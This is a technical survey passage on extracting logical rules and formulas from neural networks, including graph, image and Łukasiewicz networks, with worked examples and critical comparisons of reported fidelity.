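A large dataset can produce hundreds of rules for single outputs, too many to read. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, reduce their number by merging. They treat each rule at first as a rule set of its own and measure how similar two sets E₁ and E₂ are by the inputs they cover:

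similarity(E₁, E₂) = (number of inputs that both cover) / (number of inputs that at least one covers)

If all 16 loan applicants are equally common, "a and b" and "a and c" each cover four applicants and share two, so their similarity is 2/6, or 1/3. At each step GLocalX merges the most similar pair on a fresh batch of data and keeps the result only if it scores at least as well as the unmerged pair. The score is the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. If the merge fails this test, GLocalX tries the next most similar pair. It stops when no merge passes, then discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

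An early version of this approach, in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), reduced about 600 rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. Setzu and co-authors suggest that the final rules could replace the original model.

GLocalX assumes that similar inputs have similar explanations, which can be combined into slightly more general ones. But similar inputs can have different minimal reasons. With the deletion order d, b, c, a, two approved applicants who differ only in having a guarantor get the reasons {a, c} and {a, b}. Merging rules can also remove their guarantees. For example, if a merge turned "a and b" and "a and c" into the single rule "a", the new rule would be simpler but would approve applicants with an income and nothing else. GLocalX could still accept this merge if the batch contained few such applicants.

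*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines lists of important features instead of complete rules. The method finds groups of features that a local explainer such as LIME often marks as important together. For each group, it draws boxes around the inputs, keeping inputs with different outputs apart. It then selects a small set of boxes that covers the data. Each box is the smallest that contains its examples, so the rules don't extend to unobserved values.

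The frequency threshold can exclude rare reasons, however. If the guarantor appears in only 1% of the explanations and the threshold is 5%, no group can include it. Because some models are harder to explain than others, Müller and co-authors tested CFIRE on 14 datasets with 50 equally accurate models each, and found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models. They also let CFIRE choose between local explainers, since these often disagree about the same output, and this greatly improved the rules.

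### Local and global rules that disagree

Instance-level and model-level explanations can disagree even when they come from the same material. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) explains random forests and similar models by selecting paths from their trees. Every path is a candidate rule, so a forest of K trees with h tests on each path has up to K × 2^h candidates. The selection uses answer set programming, in which the user states the requirements for a solution and a solver searches for one that meets them. For example, a user can exclude rules that cover less than 5% of the data and ask for the most accurate and general rules with the fewest conditions.

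For a global explanation, the solver chooses among all the candidates. For a local one, it considers only the K paths that the input follows, one per tree. Takemura and Inoue give an example of each for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

- **Global:** the person works at most 89.5 hours a week, is between 27.5 and 60.5 years old and has capital gains above $7,055.50.
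- **Local:** the person works more than 30.5 hours a week, is a husband or wife, has at least some college education and works in one of five groups of occupations.

Both rules predict a high income, but working hours is the only feature they share, and the limits on it differ. Takemura and Inoue write that there is "no inherent expectation" that a global explanation will agree with a local one or include it, so someone given the local rule may not find it in the global explanation.

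The global rule sets are very short but leave out a lot. For random forests trained on the income data, the solver selected an average of 1.4 rules from about 8,180 candidates. These rules agreed with the forest on 87% of people but identified only 33% of those the forest classed as high earners. RuleFit, an older method that adds up weighted rules, agreed with the forest on 94% of people and identified 96% of its high earners, but used 358 rules and other terms.

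The local rules are not exact either, because a path determines the output of one tree, while the forest's output depends on the vote of all of them. Here are the results for random forests that predict rearrest:

| Local explanation | Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path chosen by the solver | 3.7 | 78% | 20% |
| Anchor | 2.9 | 98% | 12% |
| Sufficient reason, not simplified | 33.2 | 100% | 2% |

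A global explanation built from the paths would repeat their errors, while one built from sufficient reasons would need a great many long rules to cover everyone.

### Graph networks: from marked subgraphs to formulas

Combining explanations is harder when the inputs are graphs, because graphs have no fixed list of features. Every loan applicant has an entry for "guarantor", but the fifth atom of one molecule doesn't correspond to the fifth atom of another. A general rule about molecules therefore needs predicates, which are statements that are true or false of any molecule, such as "contains a nitro group".

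Neither of the older kinds of explanation provides rules for the whole model. An instance-level method such as GNNExplainer marks part of a real molecule, but doesn't show whether other molecules with the same part get the same output. XGNN generates a graph for a class, but that graph may not match any real molecule, and the network may put many molecules that don't contain it in the class.

Two later methods build formulas over learned concepts. GLGExplainer (Azzolin and colleagues, 2023) starts from instance-level explanations. It uses a separate program to find an important subgraph for each input, then groups the subgraphs into clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. It then learns a formula for each class, such as "concept 1 and not concept 3". GraphTrail (Armgaan and colleagues, 2024) uses computation trees as its concepts and doesn't use instance-level explanations. A computation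 tree records how information reaches a node from its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. GraphTrail runs the network many times to find the trees that matter most, then searches for a formula that combines them.

Both methods finish by showing the user a subgraph for each concept. This step, called grounding, links a predicate defined on the model's internal values to something observable in the input. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LogicXGNN* that both methods fail at this step. The methods measure fidelity with the abstract concepts, but users see only the subgraphs, which may not match the concepts.

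### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

LogicXGNN defines its predicates so that each one corresponds to parts of real inputs from the start. It works in five steps.

**1. Structural hash.** In a network with L layers, information can travel at most L edges, so a node's final values depend only on its neighbourhood up to that distance. LogicXGNN gives each neighbourhood a code based on its shape, ignoring atom types. It computes the code with the Weisfeiler–Lehman method, which labels each node, repeatedly updates the label using its neighbours' labels, and condenses the result into a short string. Neighbourhoods with the same shape always get the same code. Different shapes occasionally share a code, but standard graph networks cannot distinguish those shapes either.

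**2. Thresholded embedding.** After the last layer, each node has a list of numbers called its embedding. The network classifies a graph from the average of its nodes' embeddings. LogicXGNN fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these averages, and keeps the few embedding positions the tree uses and their thresholds. It then applies the same thresholds to each node's embedding, recording 1 for each kept position where the number reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

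**3. Predicates.** A predicate combines a code with a pattern of ones and zeros. It is true of a graph if at least one node has both.

LogicXGNN builds a table with a row for each training graph that the network classified correctly, a column for each predicate, and a 1 wherever the predicate is true of the graph. It then trains a second decision tree to predict the network's outputs from this table, and uses the tree's paths as the rules.

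**5. Grounding rules.** Finally, LogicXGNN collects the neighbourhoods that make each predicate true. If two predicates have the same code but different ones and zeros, another decision tree learns which input features distinguish them. To compare neighbourhoods, LogicXGNN first puts their positions in a fixed order, grouping interchangeable ones, such as three hydrogen atoms attached to the same carbon.

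In a small example by Geng and co-authors, nodes are type A or B and the network has one layer. The second tree uses only one predicate, p₃, whose code stands for a node with two neighbours. The resulting explanation is that a graph belongs to class 1 exactly when some node has two neighbours. Two other predicates share a code, but their grounding rules differ in requiring the central node to be type A for one and type B for the other.

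Grounding rules for real molecules are more complicated. One predicate for a network that predicts whether a molecule can enter the brain from the blood can be satisfied in two ways. In the first, a certain position holds an oxygen atom and at least one of four surrounding bonds joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position holds no oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

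This procedure loses some information. The thresholds in step 2 come from averages but apply to single nodes. If the threshold is 0.18 and a graph's three nodes have the values 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the average of 0.15 is below the threshold although one node is above it. The predicates also record only whether any node matches, so a molecule with one matching node has the same entry as a molecule with ten. The second tree therefore has to approximate a calculation that depends on the number of nodes of each kind, without having those numbers.

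### Fidelity after grounding

To measure what users actually see, Geng and colleagues apply the rules to real graphs by searching for the final subgraphs in them. Let f(G) be the network's output for a test graph G, and let w(G) be a weight that makes up for differences in the size of the classes. Then

data-grounded fidelity = (sum of w(G) over graphs where the rules give f(G)) / (sum of w(G) over all test graphs)

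A graph counts as an error if it satisfies no class's rule or the rules of more than one class. In LogicXGNN, a graph can also make a predicate true by satisfying the predicate's grounding rule, even if it contains none of the example subgraphs.

The table gives scores as percentages. "Concepts" is the fidelity before grounding, and "grounded" is the fidelity after it. The datasets cover passage from the blood into the brain (BBBP), mutations in bacteria (Mutagenicity), activity against cancer (NCI1), networks of film actors (IMDB) and artificial graphs (BAMultiShapes).

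| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, grounded | LogicXGNN, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |

Geng and co-authors report GraphTrail's results on Mutagenicity inconsistently. In their introduction, they write that it has a fidelity of 66% among its concepts and that none of its final subgraphs is chemically valid. In their results, they report a fidelity of 73.9% for the concepts and 65.9% after grounding, and they class 61.9% of the subgraphs as valid. The result of zero valid subgraphs is for BBBP.

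On BBBP, GraphTrail's formula matches the network on 97.2% of molecules when it uses the abstract concepts. But its subgraphs are all chemically impossible, so no molecule contains them. A rule that depends on them gives every molecule the same answer, which scores 50% when both classes have equal weight. A chemist who saw only the 97.2% score would trust an explanation that can't distinguish between molecules.

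However, this is at least partly a software error. Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to a function in GraphTrail's code that pairs atoms with positions by list order, although the two lists can be ordered differently. GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the bug and pointed out that it doesn't affect the fidelity of the concepts. The low grounded scores are therefore a good reason to measure grounding, but they are weaker evidence that computation trees are a poor basis for rules.

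GLGExplainer's subgraphs are valid but often unrepresentative, because a cluster can contain quite different subgraphs and the user sees only a few of them. Its rules can also contradict each other. On Mutagenicity, a subgraph that indicates one class contains a smaller subgraph that indicates the other, so some molecules satisfy both rules.

LogicXGNN has some advantages in this comparison. Its predicates can match through grounding rules, while those of the other methods need an exact subgraph. Geng and co-authors also report its best result across several tree depths. But the gaps are large on every dataset except the artificial one. LogicXGNN is also much faster, taking about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity compared with five and a half hours for GraphTrail. On three collections of more than 12,000 social networks each, the other methods did not finish within 12 hours. LogicXGNN reached 87.4%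 on one of these but only 59.7% on another, where giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

The artificial graphs also show why a plausible rule can be a poor explanation. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. LogicXGNN recovers this rule completely with a tree of depth 10, which Geng and colleagues count as a success. But the network classifies only 80.5% of the graphs correctly, so the true rule would disagree with it on about a fifth of them. Leaving misclassified graphs out of the table in step 4 biases the rules towards the true classes and away from the network's mistakes, which are often what an auditor most needs to find.

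### AXSGC: from minimal reasons to rules

LogicXGNN's predicates are not guaranteed to be sufficient for any output. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) presents AXSGC, a method that starts from minimal sufficient reasons instead. AXSGC explains networks that classify single nodes. Such a classifier might assign each paper in a citation network to a research field, using the words in the paper as features.

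AXSGC works on one simple type of network, Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), which has no thresholds or other nonlinear steps between its layers. The score of class c for node v is

score(v, c) = Σ A(v, u) × X(u, j) × Θ(j, c), summed over all nodes u and words j

Here X(u, j) is 1 if paper u contains word j and 0 otherwise, Θ(j, c) is the weight of word j for class c, and A(v, u) measures how strongly u is connected to v. The experiments use two propagation steps, so only papers within two links of v affect its scores. The network chooses the class with the highest score.

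**Worst-case margin.** Suppose the network assigns paper v to class c. Word j in paper u then contributes

δ = A(v, u) × (Θ(j, c) − Θ(j, c′))

to the lead of c over a rival class c′. To test whether a set S of these word occurrences is sufficient, AXSGC keeps everything in S and assumes the worst about the rest. Words outside S that favour c disappear, while those that favour c′ stay:

margin(c′, S) = (sum of δ over S) + (sum of the negative δ outside S)

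S is sufficient if this margin is at least zero for every rival class.

**Minimal reason for each node.** AXSGC finds a minimal reason by greedy deletion, and each test takes only a few sums because the network is linear. Suppose that there are two classes, machine learning and biology, and that the network assigns a paper to machine learning because of four word occurrences:

| Word and place | Contribution δ | Margin if deleted | Result |
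|---|---|---|---|
| "neural" in the paper itself | +3 | 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | delete |
| "training" in a cited paper | +2 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | keep |
| "data" in the paper itself | +0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | delete |
| "gene" in a cited paper | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | delete |

The minimal reason is "training" in a cited paper. If the algorithm tests "training" before "neural", it ends with "neural" in the paper itself.

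**Distance-indexed predicates.** These reasons refer to particular papers, so two similar nodes may share no part of their reasons. AXSGC therefore replaces each paper with its distance from the node. The predicate P(k, j) is true of node v if the minimal reason for v includes word j in some paper exactly k links away. In the example, P(1, "training") is true and P(0, "neural") is false.

Cavalcante and Rocha train a decision tree, with at most 12 tests on any path, to predict the network's output from these predicates. At one point they describe one tree per class, but in their experiments they fit a single tree for all classes. The paths that end in a given class form its rule set.

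They compared AXSGC with their own application of LogicXGNN to single nodes, since Geng and colleagues had only sketched how to do this. BAShapes is an artificial graph, and the others are citation networks:

| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules | Median size of a minimal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 | 32 |
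| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 | 35 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 | 292 |

On the citation networks, AXSGC was more faithful with far fewer rules, and its ten broadest rules covered between 80% and 99% of the papers. The model-level rules were also much easier to read than the instance-level explanations behind them. Rules for PubMed averaged 4.2 conditions, whereas the typical reason for a single paper contained 292 word occurrences and the longest contained more than 45,000.

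### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the reason for each node. As long as the words in the reason are kept, removing any of the other words cannot give a different class a higher score. The formula doesn't cover adding absent words or changing the links between papers. Adding a few words about biology could therefore change the classification in the example even if "training" is kept. These reasons are weaker than the sufficient reasons described earlier, which hold however the other features change.

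Cavalcante and Rocha state that the global rules have no such guarantee. The tree learns from examples like any other surrogate, and on Citeseer its predictions differ from the network's on 16.5% of the test papers. Joining the reasons themselves with "or" would have preserved the guarantee, but each of those rules would be about particular papers.

To find out which predicates are true of a new paper, a user needs the minimal reason for its classification, which AXSGC can compute only after the network has classified the paper. The tree therefore predicts each output from an explanation of that same output, which probably makes high fidelity easier to reach. LogicXGNN doesn't have this advantage, so the comparison of fidelity scores favours AXSGC.

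The predicates are also easy to misread, because a false predicate means only that the feature isn't in the minimal reason. The deletion algorithm may have removed it because what remained was enough. For example, the loan applicant who has an income, a clean record and a guarantor can get the reason {a, b}, which doesn't mean that she has no guarantor. The broadest rule for BAShapes assigns a node to the basic part of the graph, outside the added shapes, if P(0, 31) is true and P(1, 2) is false. Feature 31 marks nodes with the most links and feature 2 marks nodes with two. Cavalcante and Rocha read the rule as saying that the node has many links and no neighbour with exactly two, but a node that satisfies the rule may still have such a neighbour.

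AXSGC's exact reasons depend on the network being linear. To apply the method to other graph networks, Cavalcante and Rocha propose first training an SGC to imitate them. The guarantee would then hold for the SGC, but the original network could still classify a paper differently.

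## Rules read from a model's internal parts

Loan networks A and B give every applicant the same answer, so a method can tell them apart only by starting from their weights and hidden units. The 1995 taxonomy calls such methods decompositional. LogicXGNN is partly decompositional, since its predicates come from thresholds on internal values. All these methods turn numbers into true-or-false statements, and most lose information in the process.

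### From weights to M-of-N rules

A unit that applies a threshold is already close to a rule. Suppose a unit receives three of the loan features, income (a), clean record (b) and guarantor (c), and passes on 1 when

2.1a + 1.9b + 2.0c ≥ 3.5

Any two features add up to at least 3.9, while one alone reaches at most 2.1, so the unit computes exactly "at least 2 of the 3". This is an M-of-N rule, like the tests in TREPAN's trees. A single M-of-N rule can also describe a unit with ten equal weights that turns on when at least five of its inputs are on, which would otherwise take 252 separate AND rules.

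Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, describes KBANN, a system from the early 1990s that builds expert knowledge into a network, refines it through training and then extracts the updated rules. Before extracting the rules, its developers, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, simplified the weights by grouping those of similar size and replacing each group with its average.

Averaging can change what a unit computes. Suppose training produces the unit 2.1a + 1.9b + 1.4c ≥ 3.4. The average weight is 1.8, so any two features would reach 3.6, and the extracted rule is again "at least 2 of the 3":

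| Features present | Sum in the original unit | Original unit | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one | at most 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| income, record | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| income, guarantor | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| record, guarantor | 3.3 | 0 | 1 |
| all three | 5.4 | 1 | 1 |

The original unit computes "a and (b or c)", the loan network's formula. The extracted rule would also approve applicants with no income.

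Errors also arise when units pass on values between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. Suppose two hidden units are both at 0.6 and the next unit turns on at a sum of 1.5. It receives 1.2 and stays off, but a rule that treats both hidden units as true gives it a sum of 2 and turns it on. Each further layer can add more of these errors.

### Proving rules without reading the units

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, points out that most earlier methods turned each unit into a rule or a small set of rules. These rules describe the network's structure, but the approach works well only if the network has few connections and its units are nearly always on or off. Many networks use distributed representations, in which a single hidden unit does not stand for any clear logical statement.

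Thrun's alternative, validity interval analysis, uses the weights to prove rules about the network as a whole. To check a rule, the algorithm assumes that some input satisfies the conditions but gets a different output, and looks for a contradiction. Take the rule "income and clean record, so approve" and network A:

1. The algorithm fixes a and b at 1, lets c and d take any value from 0 to 1, and assumes that the network refuses.
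2. It works out which values each hidden unit can take. Here "b or c" and "copy of a" must both be 1.
3. It works out which values the output can take. With both hidden units at 1, the network must approve, which contradicts the assumption, so the rule holds.

In larger networks, the algorithm passes these intervals back and forth between layers, narrowing them each time. Every rule it confirms is correct, but it may fail to confirm some correct rules because it handles one layer at a time.

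Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned the movements of a robot arm with five joints. The aim was to tell safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule set only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all configurations. Positions near the table required much narrower rules. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of configurations, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%.

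Like sufficient reasons, these rules are exactly true of the network but describe only its behaviour. Here they cover only part of that behaviour.

### Image filters as predicates

An image network has no input features as readable as "guarantor", so its rules need predicates from inside the network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place, and filters in late layers often respond to objects or parts of objects. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, turn the filters of the last convolutional layer into predicates:

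1. **Measure each filter.** For image i and filter k, the strength s(i, k) is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the filter's map.
2. **Apply a threshold.** The filter counts as active if s(i, k) is above θ(k) = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation, both taken over that filter's strengths on the training images.
3. **Learn rules.** An algorithm called FOLD-SE-M receives a table of active and inactive filters with the class of each image. It looks for a general rule, then for exceptions to the rule, then for exceptions to the exceptions. A standard example is "birds fly, unless they are penguins".
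4. **Label the filters.** For each filter in the rules, the method takes the ten images with the strongest response and compares the active areas with outlines of objects that people have drawn. The filter gets the name of the object that fills the largest share of these areas, plus any others that come close.

A raw rule might assign an image to class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not, and no exception applies. After labelling, it becomes "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed, unless an exception applies".

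The rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional one. They describe the final step of this hybrid model exactly, but the original CNN only approximately, because its final layers combine the filters' strengths without thresholds.

The approximation gets worse as the number of classes grows. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, blame the thresholds, since nothing in ordinary training prepares a filter to be cut into "on" and "off". They add a penalty during training. Each class gets a few filters, chosen at random, and the penalty pushes these towards 1 for images of that class and all other filters towards 0. The table compares this method with the 2024 version that produced the shortest rules. Size is the total number of conditions in the rules:

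| Dataset | CNN accuracy | 2024 rules: accuracy | Fidelity | Size | 2025 rules: accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 | 98% | 98% | 5 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 | 95% | 95% | 7 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 | 61% | 63% | 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 | 95% | 95% | 43 |
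| Average of seven datasets | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 | 87% | 87% | 17 |

The penalty cut the average gap in accuracy between the rules and the CNN from 12 points to 3. But for ten kinds of room, the rules still classify more than a third of the images differently from the network.

Extracted rules can be accurate without being faithful to the model. In another variant, Padalkar and colleagues trained a CNN with the penalty alone, so its final layers never learned to classify. The rules extracted from its filters were right on 79% of images on average, but they matched the CNN's own output on only 24%, which made them almost useless for explaining that output.

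### Short rules over unexplained layers

*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends the approach to transformers that process images. Padalkar and Gupta replace the network's final layer with 128 new units and train these to be nearly always 0 or 1, with only a few active for any image. Rules over these units had about 12 conditions and were 98% accurate on average, compared with 92.9% for a standard vision transformer. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the standard transformer. As with NeSyFOLD, the rules are part of the new model, so they describe its last step exactly.

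Three rules sort images of rooms with 99% accuracy. The model checks them in order:

- If "bed" is active, the image is a bedroom.
- Otherwise, if "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is inactive, it is a bathroom.
- Otherwise, if "refrigerator" is active, it is a kitchen.

The second rule makes sense only after the first has failed. Read alone, it would turn every street and forest into a bathroom.

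On six of the seven datasets, the average number of rules equalled the number of classes. This makes the rules easy to read, but suggests that the model has done most of the classification before they apply. Training makes images of the same class activate more similar sets of units, so a unit labelled "bed" may really be a bedroom detector. The rules don't explain how the model's twelve transformer blocks determine whether that unit is active. Similarly, rules over the last layer of a CNN can show that the network classified an image as a bathroom because of a "bathtub" filter, but not what made that filter respond.

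The labels are also less reliable than the rules. Padalkar and Gupta found that the "bed" unit responded to beds, but the other two units responded to mixtures of things, so the labels on those two can mislead. The 2024 paper used a lenient check that counted a label as correct if even one of the named objects was visible in the active area, so longer labels scored better. A label such as "cabinets, door" can pass this check without showing which of the two the filter detected.

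### Logical formulas for single neurons

Compositional explanations, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, label a single neuron with a formula such as "(cat or car) and white". In an image network, "neuron" here means a filter together with its map. The method needs a set of images in which every pixel carries labels for the objects, colours and other concepts at that place. Let N be the set of places where the neuron's response is high, usually the top 0.5% of its values, and let L be the set of places where a formula is true. The score is their intersection over union:

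IoU(L, N) = (number of places in both L and N) / (number of places in at least one)

GLocalX uses the same measure to compare rules. A perfect match scores 1.

There are far too many formulas to test them all, so *CoSy* (2024) describes the usual shortcut, called beam search. It scores all single concepts, keeps the best few, extends each with AND, OR or NOT and another concept, and repeats this up to a set length. The search can miss the best formula. Suppose an image has eight places and a neuron responds at places 1 and 2:

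| Formula | Places where it is true | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| white | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2/5 |
| table | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | 2/5 |
| plate | 1 | 1/2 |
| white and table | 1, 2 | 1 |

A search that keeps only the best candidate starts with "plate", so it never tries "white and table". Adding one concept to "plate" never gives a score above 1/2. Practical searches keep about five candidates, which makes such misses less common but still possible.

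*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives the first practical algorithm that always finds the best formula. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest scores that any extension could reach. It discards the formula if its highest possible score is below a score that another is sure to reach. With 1,198 concepts, many overlapping, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per neuron, compared with about two minutes for a well-guided beam search.

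With these concepts, beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. But where the two methods disagreed, the average score rose only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet.

These low scores are a larger problem than the search. An IoU of 0.077 means that the neuron's high responses and the formula coincide at fewer than 8% of the places where at least one of them occurs. The cut-off for high responses partly explains the low overlap, because a common concept also covers many places where the neuron responds a little less strongly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore fits separate formulas to different ranges of a neuron's response. Still, an "optimal" formula is only the best one of limited length that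 can be built in a fixed way from the available concepts, and it may describe the neuron poorly.

### Labels that fit the data and miss the function

Two formulas can have the same score but different meanings. In one case from La Rosa and Gilpin, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", and the optimal algorithm returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The images contain no ball pits in dining rooms, so both formulas are true at the same places. The first implies that the neuron would not respond to a ball pit in a dining room, which can't be tested on these images.

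Even a label with a perfect score can be wrong. At the bank branch described earlier, the applicants with a guarantor are exactly those from the postcode district. Suppose a hidden unit copies the guarantor feature, and the list of available concepts includes "postcode" but not "guarantor". The search labels the unit "postcode" with an IoU of 1. An auditor would believe that the network has a postcode detector, although no applicant's postcode can affect the unit. To expose the error, the auditor has to change the postcode while keeping the guarantor fixed and check whether the unit's activation changes.

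Many units also respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. A formula with "or" can list what such a unit responds to, but the network may use other units to determine which of these things is present. In that case, even an accurate label for a single unit doesn't describe its role in the computation.

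A label based on a unit's responses also does not show whether the network uses that unit. Researchers can test this causally by changing the unit's value and observing the output. According to Padalkar and Gupta, a method called VisionLogic includes such a test when it links units to visual concepts.

### Equations fitted to internal values

Thresholds are unnecessary if the explanation is an equation instead of a logical rule. The physicist Miles Cranmer and colleagues showed in 2020 how to extract equations from a graph neural network that had learned to predict the motion of particles. In such a network, each particle j sends particle i a message m(i, j), a short list of numbers that depends on the properties of both. A second function, g, turns the sum of the messages into a prediction:

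acceleration of i = g(sum of m(i, j) over all other particles j)

An object's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces on it, so the messages are a natural place to look for a force law. During training, a penalty on large messages left only a few of their components active. Cranmer and colleagues then recorded these components and applied symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of variables, constants and operations for a short equation that fits the data. They recovered known force laws and found a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures.

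The search uses the network's internal values as inputs, so the resulting equation comes closer to describing the network's structure than one fitted to its predictions. The equation is approximate, because the search estimates its constants and checks it only on recorded examples. It also covers only the message function, and g needs a separate equation.

Even a network that predicts perfectly may send messages that differ from the forces. Suppose the force has components Fx and Fy, and the network sends the messages Fx + Fy and Fx − Fy. The function g can recover Fx by adding the messages and halving the result, and Fy by subtracting the second from the first and halving, so the predictions are the same as if the network had sent the forces themselves. Cranmer and colleagues found that the messages matched the forces only after the components were combined in this way. A researcher who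 doesn't know the force law beforehand has to work out which combination is physically meaningful.

In the dark matter study, the extracted formula was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. A physicist would welcome this result, but if the formula is meant to explain the network, each improvement is an error because the formula's output differs from the network's. The same is true of TREPAN's trees.

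### Networks that are formulas

Developers can train a network that already has a symbolic reading, instead of extracting symbols from an ordinary one. Research has moved in this direction. Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extract symbols from networks, 71 add symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 combine neural and symbolic parts in one system.

Łukasiewicz networks, the subject of Leandro's paper, rely on a logic in which statements can be partly true. Truth values range from 0 to 1, and the basic operations are:

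- **not x** = 1 − x
- **x and y** = max(0, x + y − 1)
- **x or y** = min(1, x + y)

A neuron can compute logical operations such as "and" and "or" exactly if it adds up its inputs with weights of −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole-number bias, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. With two inputs that each have a weight of 1, a bias of −1 gives "and" and a bias of 0 gives "or". Two such neurons are enough to compute "a and (b or c)". If every neuron has a suitable bias, the formula describes the network's structure exactly, because each operation in the formula corresponds to one neuron.

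In this logic, formulas that are equivalent in ordinary logic can have different values. If a is 0.5 and b and c are both 1, "a and (b or c)" is 0.5, but "(a and b) or (a and c)" is 1. Łukasiewicz versions of networks A and B would therefore give different outputs for an applicant whose income is half sufficient.

Whole-number weights do not always make a neuron readable. A neuron with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes "at least 2 of 3" for yes/no inputs, which is neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". Leandro's method tries to split such a neuron into two-input ones. One such split, "(x or y) and z", is wrong when x and y are true and z is false. Every other split fails in a similar way, so the extracted formula is again an approximation. The method keeps the closest split and reports how far it is from the original neuron.

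Training is the main difficulty, because the weights must end up as whole numbers, but training normally adjusts them by tiny amounts. Leandro compares three ways to get whole-number weights. Two always produce them, but the resulting neurons usually can't be read directly. The third sometimes produces readable neurons but may not reach whole numbers, and on one breast cancer dataset it failed in all ten runs. Even on artificial data generated by Łukasiewicz formulas, it recovered one formula exactly in only one of ten runs and another in five of ten.

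Only one formula in the experiments on six standard datasets was exact throughout. It came from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots, and puts a robot in the class if it has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. The formula was right on 97.2% of the test cases, although the average over ten runs was only 71.4%. It probably missed the second part of the rule that defines MONK-3, which also includes robots with a green jacket and a sword. Of the 432 possible robots, 12 belong to the class only because of that part, which is 2.8%, the same as the formula's error rate. Leandro attributes the errors to wrong labels in the data instead.

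Leandro also reports 85% accuracy for a heart disease formula that uses five of 22 features. This conflicts with the paper's main results, where the same training method scored 60.0% on that dataset in all ten runs.

The experiments include no ordinary network for comparison, so they do not measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy. Average accuracies between 47% and 71% suggest that the reduction is large, at least with current training methods.

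Other readable networks seem to lose less accuracy. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, train networks whose layers imitate an "or" of several "and" rules. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones and could handle tasks with 200 classes, on which a purely symbolic rule learner failed. But the trained layers only approximate logic, and accuracy can drop when their weights are converted to exact rules. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), one rival method failed at this step and another produced less accurate rules than the paper's own method. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) puts simplified rules back into the hidden layers of a network that predicts events, then retrains only its output layer, which raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others.

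An exact formula is also only as clear as its inputs. In one *Logic of Hypotheses* experiment, the network classified 3 × 3 boards on which handwritten digits stood for X, O or an empty cell. Its last layers could be read as a formula about these symbols, but an ordinary CNN first had to recognise them. The researchers named each of the CNN's output units by observing which digits activated it, as others do with the filters of an image network.

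## Programs and automata extracted from sequence models

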